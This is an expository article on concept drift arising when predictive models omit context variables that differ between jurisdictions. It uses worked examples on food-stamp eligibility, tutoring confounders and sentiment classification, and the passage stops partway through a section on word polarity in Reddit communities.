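# Concept drift from omitted context variables across jurisdictions

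## Concept drift and the context a model is not given

Concept drift is a change in the relationship between a predictive model's inputs and the outcome it has to predict. Most research on it concerns change over time, where a model trained on last year's records becomes less accurate as that relationship changes. The relationship can also differ between places. When the inputs omit a variable that affects the outcome, the model learns an average over the values that variable took in the training data, and this average may be wrong in another jurisdiction. The omitted variable could be an eligibility law, a regional habit of speech, or an office's way of keeping its files.

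The first example is SNAP, formerly called food stamps, which helps low-income households in the United States buy food. States run the programme, and their eligibility rules differ. *Partial Identification of Marginal Treatment Effects with discrete instruments and misreported treatment* (2021), an econometrics paper that applies its method to SNAP, gives the asset test as one such difference. An asset test limits the savings and property a household may own and still qualify.

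Suppose an agency in a state with a strict asset test trains a model on household survey data. The survey records income, family size and rent, but not savings. It also has no column for the state's rules, which are the same for everyone in the data. Among families of four with an income of $24,000 a year and average rent, half receive food stamps, so the model gives every such family a 50% chance of receiving them. In a neighbouring state with no asset test, 65% of families with the same recorded facts receive food stamps, but the model still predicts 50%. Ten times as many records from the first state would only make the 50% estimate more precise.

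Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, tested this case on real data, though between regions rather than single states. TableShift is a set of 15 prediction tasks on tabular data, each with different training and test populations. For the food-stamp task, they used records from the US Census Bureau's American Community Survey for low-income adults aged 18 to 62 with a child in the household, and held back one of ten regions, East South Central, for testing. A carefully tuned model built from decision trees was 2.39 percentage points less accurate there than on new records from the regions it was trained on.

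Gardner and colleagues name the states' differing policies as a confounder in this task. That is a reasonable guess, but the 2.39 points are not a test of it, because East South Central differs from the rest of the country in much besides its food-stamp rules. Across the 15 tasks, the loss of accuracy followed the change in how common the outcome was (a correlation of about 0.7), but showed no clear link with their measure of change in the input-output relationship. "Confounder" is also a little strong, since a confounder influences both the inputs and the output, and an asset test can reduce accuracy by influencing the output alone.

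### Three kinds of shift and two meanings of "drift"

X is the set of inputs the model receives, and Y is the output it predicts. The mapping, P(Y|X), is the probability of each output given those inputs; for the family of four, it was 50% in one state and 65% in the other. The source is the place or population that supplied the training data, and the target is the one where somebody uses the model. A context variable, C, is a condition that affects the output and could in principle be an input, such as the asset test. It is an omitted context variable if the model does not receive it.

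Sometimes the omission is deliberate. In an experiment in *Fixed-Size Active Statistical Inference* (2026), a model trained on data from California predicts the income of employed people in Alabama, Oregon, Massachusetts and Texas. Its inputs are 17 demographic and occupational variables from the 2019 American Community Survey. The researchers left out geography because the model would be used in other states. They seem to have had little choice, since a state column would hold the same value in every row of the California data, and a model can learn nothing from a constant. The predictions were most biased in Alabama and Oregon.

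Source and target can differ in several ways that look similar from outside. Under covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the mapping from inputs to outputs stays the same. The target state might have more large families, but a large family with a given income and rent has the same chance of receiving food stamps in both states. Under label shift, some outputs become more or less common, but the cases with each output look the same as before. Suppose 80% of flu patients and 10% of other patients have a fever. If an outbreak raises the share of patients with flu from 10% to 20%, the fever rate within each group stays the same. Under concept drift, P(Y|X) changes, as it does for the family of four.

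Label shift and concept drift overlap. In the flu example, the chance that a feverish patient has flu rises from 47% to 67%, so the mapping has changed too. This is a mild case, because a hospital that learns the new share of flu patients can correct every prediction with that one number. One number can't correct a model that doesn't account for an asset test, because the test excludes many families of one kind and few of another. Gardner and colleagues think almost every real shift is an unknown mixture of all three kinds of shift.

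Part of the literature uses "concept drift" much more broadly. In *One or two things we know about concept drift*, Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer (2024) define it as any change in the distribution that generates the data, which for labelled data is the joint distribution P(X,Y). Since P(X,Y) = P(X) × P(Y|X), a change in either factor counts as concept drift, so covariate shift is included. They call a change in P(Y|X) "real drift" and mention that some authors use "concept shift" only for abrupt changes. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* (2024) uses the term "Y|X-shift" for real drift.

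Concept drift is used here in the narrow sense of a change in P(Y|X) between two times or two places. In the broad sense, almost any two states would show drift because no two have the same mix of households, and the term would no longer distinguish a difference in families from a difference in rules.

Researchers disagree about how much of the accuracy loss is concept drift in this narrow sense. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular $Y|X$-Shifts* describes Y|X-shifts as prevalent in tabular data and attributes them to missing variables and hidden confounders. It contrasts this with computer vision, where people label images consistently and mostly the images change. Gardner and colleagues also studied tabular data, but suspected from an exploratory analysis that covariate shift caused much of the accuracy loss not explained by the change in outcome frequency. They called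 for further work before anyone relied on this finding.

Neither meaning of drift depends on time. *Causal Explanation of Concept Drift* (Komnick, Lammers and colleagues, 2025) makes this explicit for the broad meaning by attaching a distribution to each point *t* of an abstract "time domain", where *t* may be a clock reading, a location or a computer in a network. Drift exists when the distributions at different points differ or, equivalently, when the data and *t* are statistically dependent, so that a record carries some information about where or when it arose. The narrow definition generalizes in the same way, with P(Y|X) in place of the whole distribution. Time and place still differ in practice, because a model can discard last year's patterns once the year is over, while an agency may need correct predictions in two states at once.

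### Hidden context

Widmer and Kubat (1996), in *Learning in the Presence of Concept Drift and Hidden Contexts*, called something that the learner never observes but that can cause drift a "hidden context". They cite a 1986 paper by Schlimmer and Granger for the term "concept drift". Their algorithms deal with change over time, but one of their first examples is geographical: a day considered mild in Siberia would not be considered mild in Central Africa.

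Their worked example comes from a system Kubat had built to balance the load in a computer cluster. The system had to learn when a machine was overloaded and should hand work to another. The right rule depended on how much the current work used the disk, processor and memory, but the system had access only to queue lengths. When the mix of work changed, the same queue lengths called for a different decision. Similarly, the correct output differs between the families with identical survey answers on either side of a state line.

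Widmer and Kubat designed a family of learners, called FLORA, for this situation. For each example, a FLORA learner makes a prediction, receives the correct answer and revises its rules, which it bases on a window of recent, trusted examples. A short window holds too few examples for stable rules, and a long one slows the reaction to a change. FLORA2 adjusts the window's size as it learns. It has what amounts to an early drift detector, which discards a fifth of the window when accuracy is low and falling or when the number of rules suddenly grows. FLORA3 also stores old rules and tries them again when the context seems to have changed, so that a weather forecasting system, for example, need not relearn winter every year.

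These methods assume that the correct answer arrives immediately after each prediction, that the newest examples are the relevant ones, and that the context stays the same for long stretches, though it may change drastically when it does change. Some restriction of this sort is unavoidable because, as Widmer and Kubat explain from earlier theoretical work, no learner can follow a concept that flips at random between "always yes" and "always no" after every example.

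The first of these assumptions fails as soon as a model is used in a new state, because the correct answers for the new households aren't available unless someone collects them. The store of old rules helps only if the new state resembles a context the learner has already encountered.

In *Extracting Hidden Context*, Harries, Sammut and Horn (1998) worked with past data that was all available at once. They argued that ordinary batch learners do badly when hidden context changes because such learners assume that one set of rules fits every training record. Their method, contextual clustering, uses an ordinary batch learner to find stable hidden contexts in the data, along with a concept that holds within each one. They report applying it successfully to a control task in a flight simulator, and they present it as suitable for contexts that show up in time or in spatial attributes.

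That last condition makes the approach relevant to jurisdictions and also limits it. The context may be hidden, but the order, dates or locations of the records must reflect it, and it must stay stable long enough to form a cluster. The batch must also include records from that context. If every record comes from a state with an asset test, clustering cannot reveal the rules of a state without one.

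### Context validity

Political scientists have worked on this last problem under another name. In *Elements of External Validity*, Egami and Hartman (2023) ask when a causal effect measured in one study will hold elsewhere. They separate four things that may differ between the study and its target: population, treatment, outcome and context. Differences in context raise the question of context validity, or C-validity, which concerns variables that are constant within the study.

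One of their examples is an experiment in Miami-Dade County in 2015, in which a ten-minute conversation on the doorstep reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. The same person might have responded differently in New York City in 2020. To carry the result over, a researcher has to name and measure the context moderators, the variables through which a place changes the effect; Egami and Hartman suggest the number of transgender people in the neighbourhood. The researcher then has to assume that the place makes no difference beyond those variables. They call this the contextual exclusion restriction:

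$$Y_i(T = t, M = m, c) = Y_i(T = t, M = m, c^*)$$

Here $Y_i$ is the outcome for person *i*, *T* the treatment, *M* the context moderators, and *c* and *c\** the two contexts. The assumption is that the outcome is the same in both contexts when the treatment and moderators are held fixed. Randomising an experiment cannot make this true, so the researcher has to justify it using knowledge of the subject.

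Whether a variable raises a problem of context or of population depends on the data. A study of voter turnout in one safe electoral district in Florida contains no information about competitive districts, so applying its result to a competitive district raises a problem of context, or C-validity. A study of the whole state covers both kinds of district. New York may have them in different proportions, but this is a problem of population, and a researcher can adjust for it.

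Egami and Hartman write about causal effects, while the food-stamp model has the more modest task of predicting who receives food stamps, not what would happen if a legislature changed the rules. Their distinction is still useful for prediction. If the training data come from several states with different asset tests, a model that receives each state's rule as an input may learn what difference the rule makes. A model trained on data from a single state cannot learn this, however large the sample. For the same reason, the Californian income model cannot learn what difference is made by anything that is uniform across California.

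### What a jurisdiction bundles together

A jurisdiction is a territory with its own laws and administration, such as a country or a US state. Several context variables usually change at once from one jurisdiction to another, so it is hard to tell which of them made a model's predictions less accurate. Including the state's name as a column does not identify the variable responsible, because the name stands for all of them together.

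Law is the easiest to deal with because states publish their rules. Institutions are harder. Gardner and colleagues point out that cuts to social services in many states make it difficult for outreach workers to ensure that eligible people get their benefits. Two states with the same asset test could therefore still differ in how many qualifying families enrol. Language matters most where the input is text, because a model may have to treat the same word differently depending on where it comes from, as with the Siberian "mild".

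Populations differ too, and the effect depends on whether the records capture the difference. If the target state has older residents and age is an input, the result is covariate shift, but a difference in something unrecorded can cause concept drift. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) gives the example of medical diagnosis, where behaviour, genetics and geography are often unobserved and vary in distribution between settings. Where more people smoke, for instance, the same recorded symptoms may point to a different disease, and a model without a smoking variable cannot adjust for this.

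Record-keeping is easy to overlook because it can change the recorded value of Y while nothing changes in people's lives. Many people who receive food stamps don't report them in household surveys. *Partial Identification of Marginal Treatment Effects with discrete instruments and misreported treatment* cites a 1997 study by Bollinger and David, who compared answers in one federal survey with administrative records. They found errors in more than 12% of reports of food-stamp receipt, and the errors were related to the respondents' characteristics. A model trained on survey answers learns to predict who reports receiving food stamps. If people in the target state report less reliably, the model's measured accuracy will change even where the rules and the families are the same.

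## How a missing variable changes the mapping from place to place

Suppose a third state has the same asset test as the first, and both have families of four like those in the food-stamp example, with an income of $24,000 and average rent. In both states, 60% of these families with savings below the limit receive food stamps, as do 10% of those above it, perhaps because the test exempts some kinds of savings. In the first state, 20% of the families are above the limit, so the overall rate is 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50%. In the third, 40% are above it, so the rate is 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 10% = 40%. The law is the same, and a family with given savings has the same chance of receiving food stamps in either state. But a model trained in the first state on only income, family size and rent would predict a rate ten percentage points too high in the third.

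The general version needs one line of probability. For a place *d*, an input *x*, an output *y* and a context *c*,

$$P_d(y|x) = \sum_c P_d(y,c|x) = \sum_c P_d(y|x,c)\,P_d(c|x)$$

This is the law of total probability, and it holds for any variable *c* at all. The substantive assumption is that the mapping is the same everywhere once the context is among the inputs, so that the *d* in $P_d(y|x,c)$ can go:

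$$P_d(y|x) = \sum_c P(y|x,c)\,P_d(c|x)$$

Only $P_d(c|x)$ still depends on the place. It is the mix of contexts among cases with the same recorded inputs, such as the 80/20 split in the first state. A model trained without *c* learns the average weighted by the source's mix.

Barboza, Barddal and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective*, derive the same formula with room for further unrecorded causes. They use Bayes' theorem to explain why the weights change:

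$$P_d(c|x) = \frac{P_d(x|c)\,P_d(c)}{P_d(x)}$$

The context may be more common in one place, which changes $P_d(c)$. It may also occur with different inputs, which changes $P_d(x|c)$. The third state might have more savers overall, or the same number of savers but more of them at this income level.

Subtracting one place's average from the other's gives the drift at a particular input:

$$P_B(y|x) - P_A(y|x) = \sum_c P(y|x,c)\,\big[P_B(c|x) - P_A(c|x)\big]$$

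For this to differ from zero, the context must still help predict *y* once *x* is known. If $P(y|x,c)$ is the same for every *c*, it comes out of the sum, and the terms in brackets add up to zero because each state's mix of contexts adds up to 100%. The mix must also differ between the states. Savings could have a large effect on who receives food stamps and still cause no drift, as long as families with the same *x* had the same distribution of savings in both states.

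When the context has only two values, these conditions are sufficient as well as necessary, because the sum reduces to a product, which is zero only if one of its factors is zero. In the example, the product is (10% − 60%) × (0.4 − 0.2), or −10 percentage points. With three or more values, the effects can cancel. Suppose the chance of receiving food stamps is 60% with no savings, 35% with moderate savings and 10% with large savings. A state then has a rate of 35% whether the three groups make up 20%, 60% and 20% of its families or 40%, 20% and 40%. This cancellation is not safe to rely on, because it would have to recur at every other combination of income, family size and rent.

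### How covariate shift becomes concept drift

If the survey recorded savings, the first and third states would differ only in how often each combination of inputs occurs. This would be covariate shift, which does not change the mapping. Without the savings column, the same difference between the states becomes concept drift.

Tasche (2022), in *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift*, calls covariate shift "fragile" for this reason. In one of his examples, adapted here to the survey, a model keeps only a single useless column, such as whether the household's phone number ends in an odd digit. The best such a model can do is predict the overall rate of food stamp receipt for everyone. That rate differs between states with different families, so the mapping from phone number to food stamps changes, even though phone numbers are unrelated to receipt and the mapping from the full inputs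 is identical.

In his main theorem, he proves that dropping inputs preserves covariate shift for every target whose input combinations all occur in the source exactly when the remaining inputs are sufficient. Sufficient inputs give the same probability for the output in the source as the full set did. The proof relies on the fact that any subgroup of the source could itself be a target. For example, a state might contain only families above the savings limit. The mapping from income, rent and savings is unchanged there, but the rate for the recorded facts is 10%, not 50%. Inputs that preserve covariate shift for every subgroup must therefore already give the right probability in each one. Tasche adds that an insufficient set may still preserve it for a particular target, as happened when the three savings groups cancelled.

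Recording a variable coarsely can shift the mapping just as omitting it can. In another of Tasche's examples, a single number imperfectly separates two classes, whose averages are 0 and 1.5, and the target's numbers cluster around 2.5. If the analyst records only whether the number exceeds a threshold, the mapping shifts no matter where the threshold is. Among cases above the threshold, those in the target lie further up, where the positive class is more likely. A survey that asks for income in two or three broad bands has this problem even though it does record income.

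Omitting a variable causes fewer problems under label shift. If a clinic stops recording coughs, the fever rates among flu patients and among other patients stay the same, so the correction for a new share of flu patients still works, though less precisely.

### An effect that changes sign

Missing context can do worse than move a rate by ten points. Suppose that in two states a pupil's exam score depends on tutoring, *x*, and on earlier attainment, *c*:

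$$Y = x + 2c + \text{noise}$$

Each quantity is measured from its average, so a negative *x* means less tutoring than usual. In state A, parents pay for tutoring, and pupils who already do well get more of it: the mean of *c* given *x* is 0.5*x*. State B provides tutoring for pupils who have fallen behind, and there the mean of *c* given *x* is −0.75*x*. The records contain tutoring and scores but not earlier attainment, so the best prediction puts the mean of *c* in place of *c*:

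$$E_A[Y|x] = x + 2(0.5x) = 2x$$
$$E_B[Y|x] = x + 2(-0.75x) = -0.5x$$

An extra unit of tutoring raises a pupil's score by one in both state A and state B. A model trained in A has a slope of 2, because tutored pupils there were already stronger. A model trained in B has a slope of −0.5, which a reader might mistake for evidence that tutoring does harm.

If somebody uses A's model in B, its prediction for each pupil differs from the best available one by 2.5*x*. The squared difference is 6.25*x*², so if the average of *x*² is 1, the model's average squared error is 6.25 above the minimum possible without knowing *c*. Predicting the average score for every pupil in B would give an error only 0.25 above that minimum, so the state would do far better using the average than using A's model.

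No function of *x* is optimal in both states, because a function returns one number for each input, and at *x* = 1 the best prediction is 2 in A and −0.5 in B. Using a neural network instead of a straight line doesn't help, since a straight line is already the best function of *x* within each state. The argument requires common support, meaning input values that occur in both states. If the amounts of tutoring in A and B never overlapped, one function could follow A's line over A's range and B's line over B's range.

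The conclusion also depends on how the prediction is scored. It holds for squared error and for predicted probabilities, but the best yes-or-no answer can stay the same even when the probability differs between places. If a family's chance of receiving food stamps is 90% in one state and 70% in another, "yes" is the better guess in both, though it will be wrong three times as often in the second.

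If the two states have equal numbers of pupils and the same spread of tutoring, the best slope for their pooled data is 0.75, halfway between 2 and −0.5. Its excess squared error is 1.56 in each state. This is much lower than the error from using A's model in B, but the pooled slope is wrong for both states and isn't the true effect of tutoring either. If 90% of the pupils come from A, the pooled slope is 1.75, with an excess error of 0.06 in A and 5.06 in B. A model can therefore have a good average score while fitting the smaller state poorly.

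The pooled slope can even have the opposite sign from the slope in every individual place. *When Shift Happens* (Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal et al., 2025) plots a case where the output rises with the input in every environment, but the pooled line slopes down because the average of the hidden variable differs between environments. This is Simpson's paradox. A model with a column for the state and a separate slope for each state would be right in every state it was trained on, but it would have no slope for a new one.

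Dharmakeerthi, Hur and Liang (2026), in *Learning When the Concept Shifts*, analyse a general linear model in which a hidden confounder affects both the inputs and the output. With one input and one confounder, their formula for the best slope in place *d* comes down to

$$\beta_d = \beta^* + \gamma\,\delta\,\frac{E_d[c^2]}{E_d[x^2]}$$

Here β\* is the effect of the input on the output, γ the effect of the confounder on the output, and δ the effect of the confounder on the input. The last term is the bias from leaving the confounder out. They prove, for a version with several inputs, that if the spread of the confounder differs between source and target, there are values of γ for which the best linear predictors also differ. Because δ is the same everywhere in their model, a change in the confounder's spread changes the size of the bias but, with one input, can't reverse its direction. The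 change is more drastic in the tutoring example because the states hand out tutoring by opposite rules, which amounts to changing the sign of δ.

Dharmakeerthi and colleagues also point out that a standard remedy for covariate shift, giving more weight to source cases whose inputs are common in the target, fails here. In the tutoring example, the amounts of tutoring can have exactly the same distribution in both states. Every weight is then 1, and reweighting leaves the model unchanged.

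### What the missing variable affects

Causal graphs, in which an arrow runs from each cause to its effect, can show which kind of shift a hidden variable produces. Reddy and colleagues draw three, each with a hidden variable U whose distribution differs between environments. If U affects the inputs and the inputs affect the output, the result is covariate shift. If U affects the output and the output affects the inputs, the result is label shift. If U affects both, then the inputs, the output, and the relationship between them in either direction can all change. In all three cases, the joint distribution of inputs and output for a fixed value of U stays the same, but nobody can use that stability directly while U is unrecorded.

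Two more graphs are worth adding because the effect of a hidden variable depends on whether the inputs cause the output or the output causes the inputs. For example, income partly determines whether a household gets food stamps, whereas a model that predicts flu from fever is predicting a cause from its effect. The table assumes that no other hidden variable has an effect.

| The hidden variable affects | Inputs cause the output (income and food stamps) | Output causes the inputs (flu and fever) |
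|---|---|---|
| only the inputs | Covariate shift; the mapping stays the same | The mapping changes; the output is as common as before |
| only the output | The mapping changes; the inputs are as common as before | Label shift, which changes the mapping in a way that one number can correct |
| both | Everything can change | Everything can change |

A higher minimum wage belongs in the top left cell if its only effect is to raise incomes. There are then fewer poor households, but a household with a given income is just as likely to receive food stamps. Outreach work belongs in the cell below. A state that pays people to help families apply will have more recipients at every income level than one that doesn't, and comparing the two states' incomes would not reveal this difference.

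The top right cell is less obvious. Suppose clinics in one region record a fever from a lower temperature, so that 90% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a recorded fever, compared with 80% and 10% elsewhere. If one patient in ten has flu, the chance that a patient with a recorded fever has it is 33% in that region and 47% elsewhere. The threshold doesn't affect who catches flu, so it is neither a cause of the output nor a confounder. It still changes the mapping, because a recorded fever is weaker evidence of flu when the threshold is lower. For the context to matter once *x* is known, it only has to add information about the output, which it can do without causing the output.

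In the tutoring example, earlier attainment affects both the input and the output, so it belongs in the bottom row. Product type may well affect both for reviews, where "unpredictable" can be praise for a film's plot or criticism of a car's steering.

### A law that never varies in the training data

Savings differ from family to family within a state, but the state's own law does not. When the context is constant in each place, the sum in the averaging formula has a single term:

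$$P_A(y|x) = P(y|x,\text{asset test}), \qquad P_B(y|x) = P(y|x,\text{no asset test})$$

Data from A contain no information about the expression for B. Abolishing the asset test might raise the rate among the families of four from 50% to 65%, or it might change nothing. State A has never abolished its test, so its records would be the same in either case, and no method that uses only those records can determine which is true.

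A column for the law would be useless, like a state column in the Californian income data, because it would have the same value in every row. In a linear model *Y* = *a* + *bx* + *gc* with *c* = 1 in every row, the data determine only the sum *a* + *g*, so any value of *g* fits equally well if *a* is adjusted to match. A fitting routine that prefers small coefficients will set *g* to zero, and the model will then predict that abolishing the test has no effect.

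*Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017) defines its task with one context variable that equals 0 in every source domain and 1 in every target domain. Other context variables, such as the dose of a drug or the laboratory that took the measurements, need not follow this pattern. Adding more source domains of the same kind doesn't help, because the first variable is still 0 in all of them. Similarly, an agency with data only from states that have an asset test needs something besides those data to make predictions for a state without one, such as the wording of the statute or an assumption that some relationship is the same under both laws.

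If the law is an input, a single function $P(y|x,c)$ describes both states, so they formally differ only by covariate shift. But the source data do not constrain that function for households without an asset test, because the source contains no such households. Tasche excludes targets that share no input combinations with the source, because nobody can learn the relevant part of the mapping from the source data.

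Records from one state without the test would give the agency a comparison, but a model with a column for the law would attribute the whole 15-point difference to the law, even if other differences between the states caused some of it. To isolate the law's share, the agency would need records from several states with the test and several without it, or from a state that changed its law while little else changed.

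### Sorting drift by its cause

Barboza and colleagues classify drift by what has changed in the process that generates the data. They describe this process with a structural causal model, which gives a formula for computing each variable from its direct causes and random noise. They write about change over time, but the process can differ between two states in the same ways.

Barboza and colleagues' broadest distinction is between explicit drift, which begins in an observed variable, and latent drift, which begins in an unobserved one. They then divide drift by the part of the model that changes. Exogenous drift is a change in the distribution of a variable that has no causes within the model. Endogenous drift is a change in the formula for a variable that has causes within the model, and they call it target drift when that variable is the output. Confounder drift is a change in the distribution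 of a variable that influences both the input and the output. In structural drift, a variable gains or loses a direct cause. They match exogenous drift with a change in the distribution of the inputs, and the other kinds with a change in P(Y|X).

One example of confounder drift is a treatment that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients. If the typical patient becomes sicker, the observed link between treatment and recovery changes, even though the treatment's effect on a patient of a given severity stays the same. The average effect may also change, because it depends on the mix of severities among patients. Even a perfect experiment in one region could therefore give the wrong average effect for another.

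The tutoring example is endogenous drift because the two states use different formulas for who gets tutoring, though their pupils may have had the same earlier attainment. It would be target drift if examiners in B used a different marking scheme, so that the same tutoring and attainment led to a different score. As an example of structural drift, Barboza and colleagues describe a new tax that begins to affect demand for a product when previously only the price did. Abolishing an asset test is structural drift in the opposite direction, since savings no longer affect who receives food stamps.

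A model that receives the confounder can keep using the mapping it learned after confounder drift. Target drift changes the formula that combines the variables, so including every variable in the model is not enough. Methods for finding a relationship common to all environments assume that this formula does not change, as Barboza and colleagues note.

To see how each type of drift appears in data, they simulated streams of 20,000 records with a change after every 2,000. Target drift changed the estimated mapping but not the distribution of the inputs, while confounder drift changed both. Exogenous drift also changed the estimated mapping, even though the formula for the output stayed the same. A likely reason is that they estimated the mapping by fitting a logistic regression to 200 records at a time, and a simple model's best fit can change when the distribution of the inputs changes. In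 some streams, target drift hardly affected accuracy because the inputs included consequences of the output, from which the output could be predicted whatever the formula was.

Barboza and colleagues warn that different patterns in a simulation do not let anyone identify the changed mechanism from observations alone, especially when confounders are unobserved. Their discussion also presents confounder drift as evidence that accuracy can fall without a change in P(Y|X), although their own proof shows that such drift may change P(Y|X). The mapping from X and the confounder together to Y stays the same.

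The type of drift can also depend on which variables the analyst puts in the model. If the model has no variable for the law, abolishing the asset test is structural drift. If the law is a variable with the values "test" and "no test", abolishing the test is exogenous drift, because the variable takes a new value and the formula for food stamps, which already covered both laws, is unchanged.

### Is all concept drift missing context?

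Every case of concept drift can be described as a matter of missing context, but the literature contains weaker and stronger versions of this claim. A review, *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020), suggests only that changes in hidden variables might be the cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) lists unrecorded confounders as one cause of a change in P(Y|X), along with changes in measurement error and in people's behaviour. The strong version is in *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021), which introduces a hidden context variable that determines the current distribution of the data, so that a drift in the context is by definition equivalent to a drift in the distribution.

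*Joint Causal Inference from Multiple Contexts* (2016) contains the construction that makes the strong version true. If a variable follows formula A in one setting and formula B in another, an analyst can write a single formula with a switch, which applies A when the context variable equals "A" and B when it equals "B". For jurisdictions, the switch is the name of the place:

$$P_d(y|x) = P(y|x,\,C=d)$$

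If C is the name of the state, conditioning on C in effect gives each state its own fixed mapping. This can account for differences between states in any dataset, whether they come from savings, clerks' habits or a fault in one state's computers, so it can't be evidence for any of these causes. It also gives no prediction for a new state, whose name never occurred in training.

The same work warns against reading too much into such a label. In one experiment on immune cells, researchers divided the cells into batches at random and added a different chemical to each. A difference between batches need not come from the chemicals, because the batches may also have been handled by different assistants or at different times of day. The problem is worse for states, because people are not assigned to them at random.

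The claim becomes informative when an agency can measure C without knowing the name of the state, and the values of C recur in several states. Savings meet both conditions, and the claim is then that families with the same income, size, rent and savings have the same chance of receiving food stamps in any state with the same law. A survey that records savings could prove this wrong. If it does not, an agency can use the claim to predict the rate in a new state before seeing a single case from there. In a state with the same asset test where 30% of the families of four are above the limit, the rate should be 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%. For a model that predicts employment, trained in West Virginia and used in Maryland, Cai and colleagues similarly suggest looking for additional inputs that make the mapping similar in both states, and collecting new data in Maryland if that fails.

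An obvious candidate for the missing variable can fail such a test. *Hidden Covariate Shift* (2019) describes an experiment with two sets of Amazon reviews. The researchers chose the source data so that 80% of the reviews from one set and 20% of those from the other were positive. In the target data, both figures were 50%. The paper explains that working out which set a review came from helps to predict its sentiment in the source but not in the target. Supplying the set of origin as an input would not remove the drift, because the link between origin and sentiment changed. The context that matters is the researchers' rule for selecting reviews, which was constant in the source.

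No data can refute the general claim that some missing variable explains why the mapping changes from place to place, because anyone who believes it can answer a failed test by proposing another variable. That is a good reason to argue about particular variables instead. Where no particular variable has passed a test, the description in *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) applies: no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relationship between inputs and output, and a model has to learn about them afterwards, possibly from new labelled examples.

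## Sentiment classification as a worked case

Sentiment classification means predicting from a text whether its writer's opinion is positive or negative, or how many stars the writer would give. It is a useful case for the missing-context explanation because the candidates for the missing variable are easy to name, including the product under review, the writer, and the reader who judges the text.

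Mukherjee (2012), in *Sentiment Analysis*, a survey of the field, quotes a 2009 definition under which an opinion has five parts: an object, the feature of it under discussion, the sentiment, the person who holds the opinion, and the time. A classifier usually receives only the text and has to infer the rest, which is sometimes impossible. "Go read the book" is praise in a book review, but in a film review Mukherjee takes it as advice to the director. "Samsung is better than Nokia" is positive or negative depending on which company the analysis is for.

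### Whose judgement the label records

Training data for this task contain one of two kinds of label. On a review site, the label can be the star rating the writer gave with the text. Where there are no ratings, researchers pay readers (annotators) to judge each text, and usually take a majority vote. Both kinds of label are called "sentiment", and the same software can learn from either, but they leave out different context.

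A star rating depends on the writer's habits. *Improving Review Representations with User Attention and Product Attention for Sentiment Classification* (Wu, Dai and colleagues, 2018) describes a lenient reviewer who calls an ordinary product "good" and a critical one who saves the word for excellent products. The same sentence might come with three stars from the first reviewer and five from the second. The rating also depends on whatever the writer experienced but didn't mention, though not on who reads the review later.

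An annotator's label depends on who reads the text. Five people in Singapore and five in South Africa may vote differently on the same text, even though the writer and the product are the same. Annotators have only the text to go on, so their labels follow it more closely than star ratings do, but they interpret it using their own knowledge of slang and their own sense of what is sarcastic.

Mixing star ratings with labels from hired readers can look like concept drift between countries. Suppose a shop trains a classifier on star ratings from its home market and tests it abroad against hired readers' votes. The mapping from text to label will differ even if people in both countries write and rate the same way, because the label Y is a different quantity in each dataset.

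### A one-word review

The numbers in this example are invented. A review contains the word "unpredictable" and nothing that reveals the product. If the product is a film, the writer's rating is positive with a probability of 0.8. If it is a car, the probability is 0.1. These probabilities are the same in markets A and B, but 90% of such reviews in A are about films, compared with 20% in B. The averaging formula gives the share of positive ratings in each market:

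$$P_A(\text{positive}) = 0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.73$$
$$P_B(\text{positive}) = 0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.24$$

A model that receives only the text must give all these reviews the same label. If it was trained in A, that label is "positive", which is correct 73% of the time in A and 24% of the time in B. A model that also receives the product type can label the film reviews "positive" and the car reviews "negative". In either market, it labels 80% of the film reviews and 90% of the car reviews correctly.

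| Answer | Correct in A | Correct in B |
|---|---|---|
| Always "positive" | 73% | 24% |
| Always "negative" | 27% | 76% |
| "Positive" for films, "negative" for cars | 81% | 88% |

A developer with data only from A might reasonably decide not to record the product type, because it raises accuracy there by just eight points. In B, it would raise the accuracy of the developer's model by 64 points. How much a variable improves accuracy in the source is therefore a poor guide to how much omitting it will reduce accuracy in the target.

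The best text-only answer changes from "positive" to "negative" when fewer than four sevenths of these reviews, or about 57%, are about films. In a third market where 70% are about films, the model from A is right only 59% of the time. Retraining on local labels would not raise accuracy there, because "positive" is still the better answer, but adding the product type would raise it to 83%.

Now suppose instead that annotators in country A supply all the labels, and that the model does receive the product type. Annotators in A judge 80% of the film reviews positive. Annotators in B agree with them about cars but prefer to know how a film ends, and would judge only 40% of the same film reviews positive. The model answers "positive" for all the film reviews, which is wrong for 60% of them by the standard of readers in B.

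The developer cannot discover this from the training data because the annotator's country is the same in every row, just as the asset test is in a single state's records.

Real datasets often don't record which countries their annotators come from. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* (Lee, Jung et al., 2023) lists seven earlier datasets for detecting toxic language. One used annotators from the United States and Canada. The other six have no information about the annotators' countries, so their labels may be an average over an unknown mix of countries.

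### Words that change polarity

Hamilton, Clark and colleagues (2016), in *Inducing Domain-Specific Sentiment Lexicons from Unlabeled Corpora*, measured how the polarity of words differs between Reddit communities. Using comments from 2014, they scored the 5,000 most frequent words, excluding function words such as "the", in each of the 250 communities with the most comments.

Their method, SentProp, needs no labelled texts. It first represents each word as a list of 300 numbers computed from the words that tend to occur near it, so words used in similar surroundings have similar numbers. It then links each word to the words with the most similar numbers, forming a network. Random walks through this network start from ten words that are positive almost everywhere, such as "love" and "awesome", and from ten negative ones, such as "hate" and "terrible". A word gets a high score if the walks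 from the positive words reach it more often than the walks from the negative words.

By this measure, "soft" is positive in r/TwoXChromosomes, a community about women's perspectives, and negative in r/sports. The reverse is true of "crazy" and "insane". To see how typical such differences are, Hamilton and colleagues compared 1,000 random pairs of communities with similar vocabularies, using the quarter of their shared words with the strongest sentiment. Many pairs had a low Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement that is 1 if two communities rank the words identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

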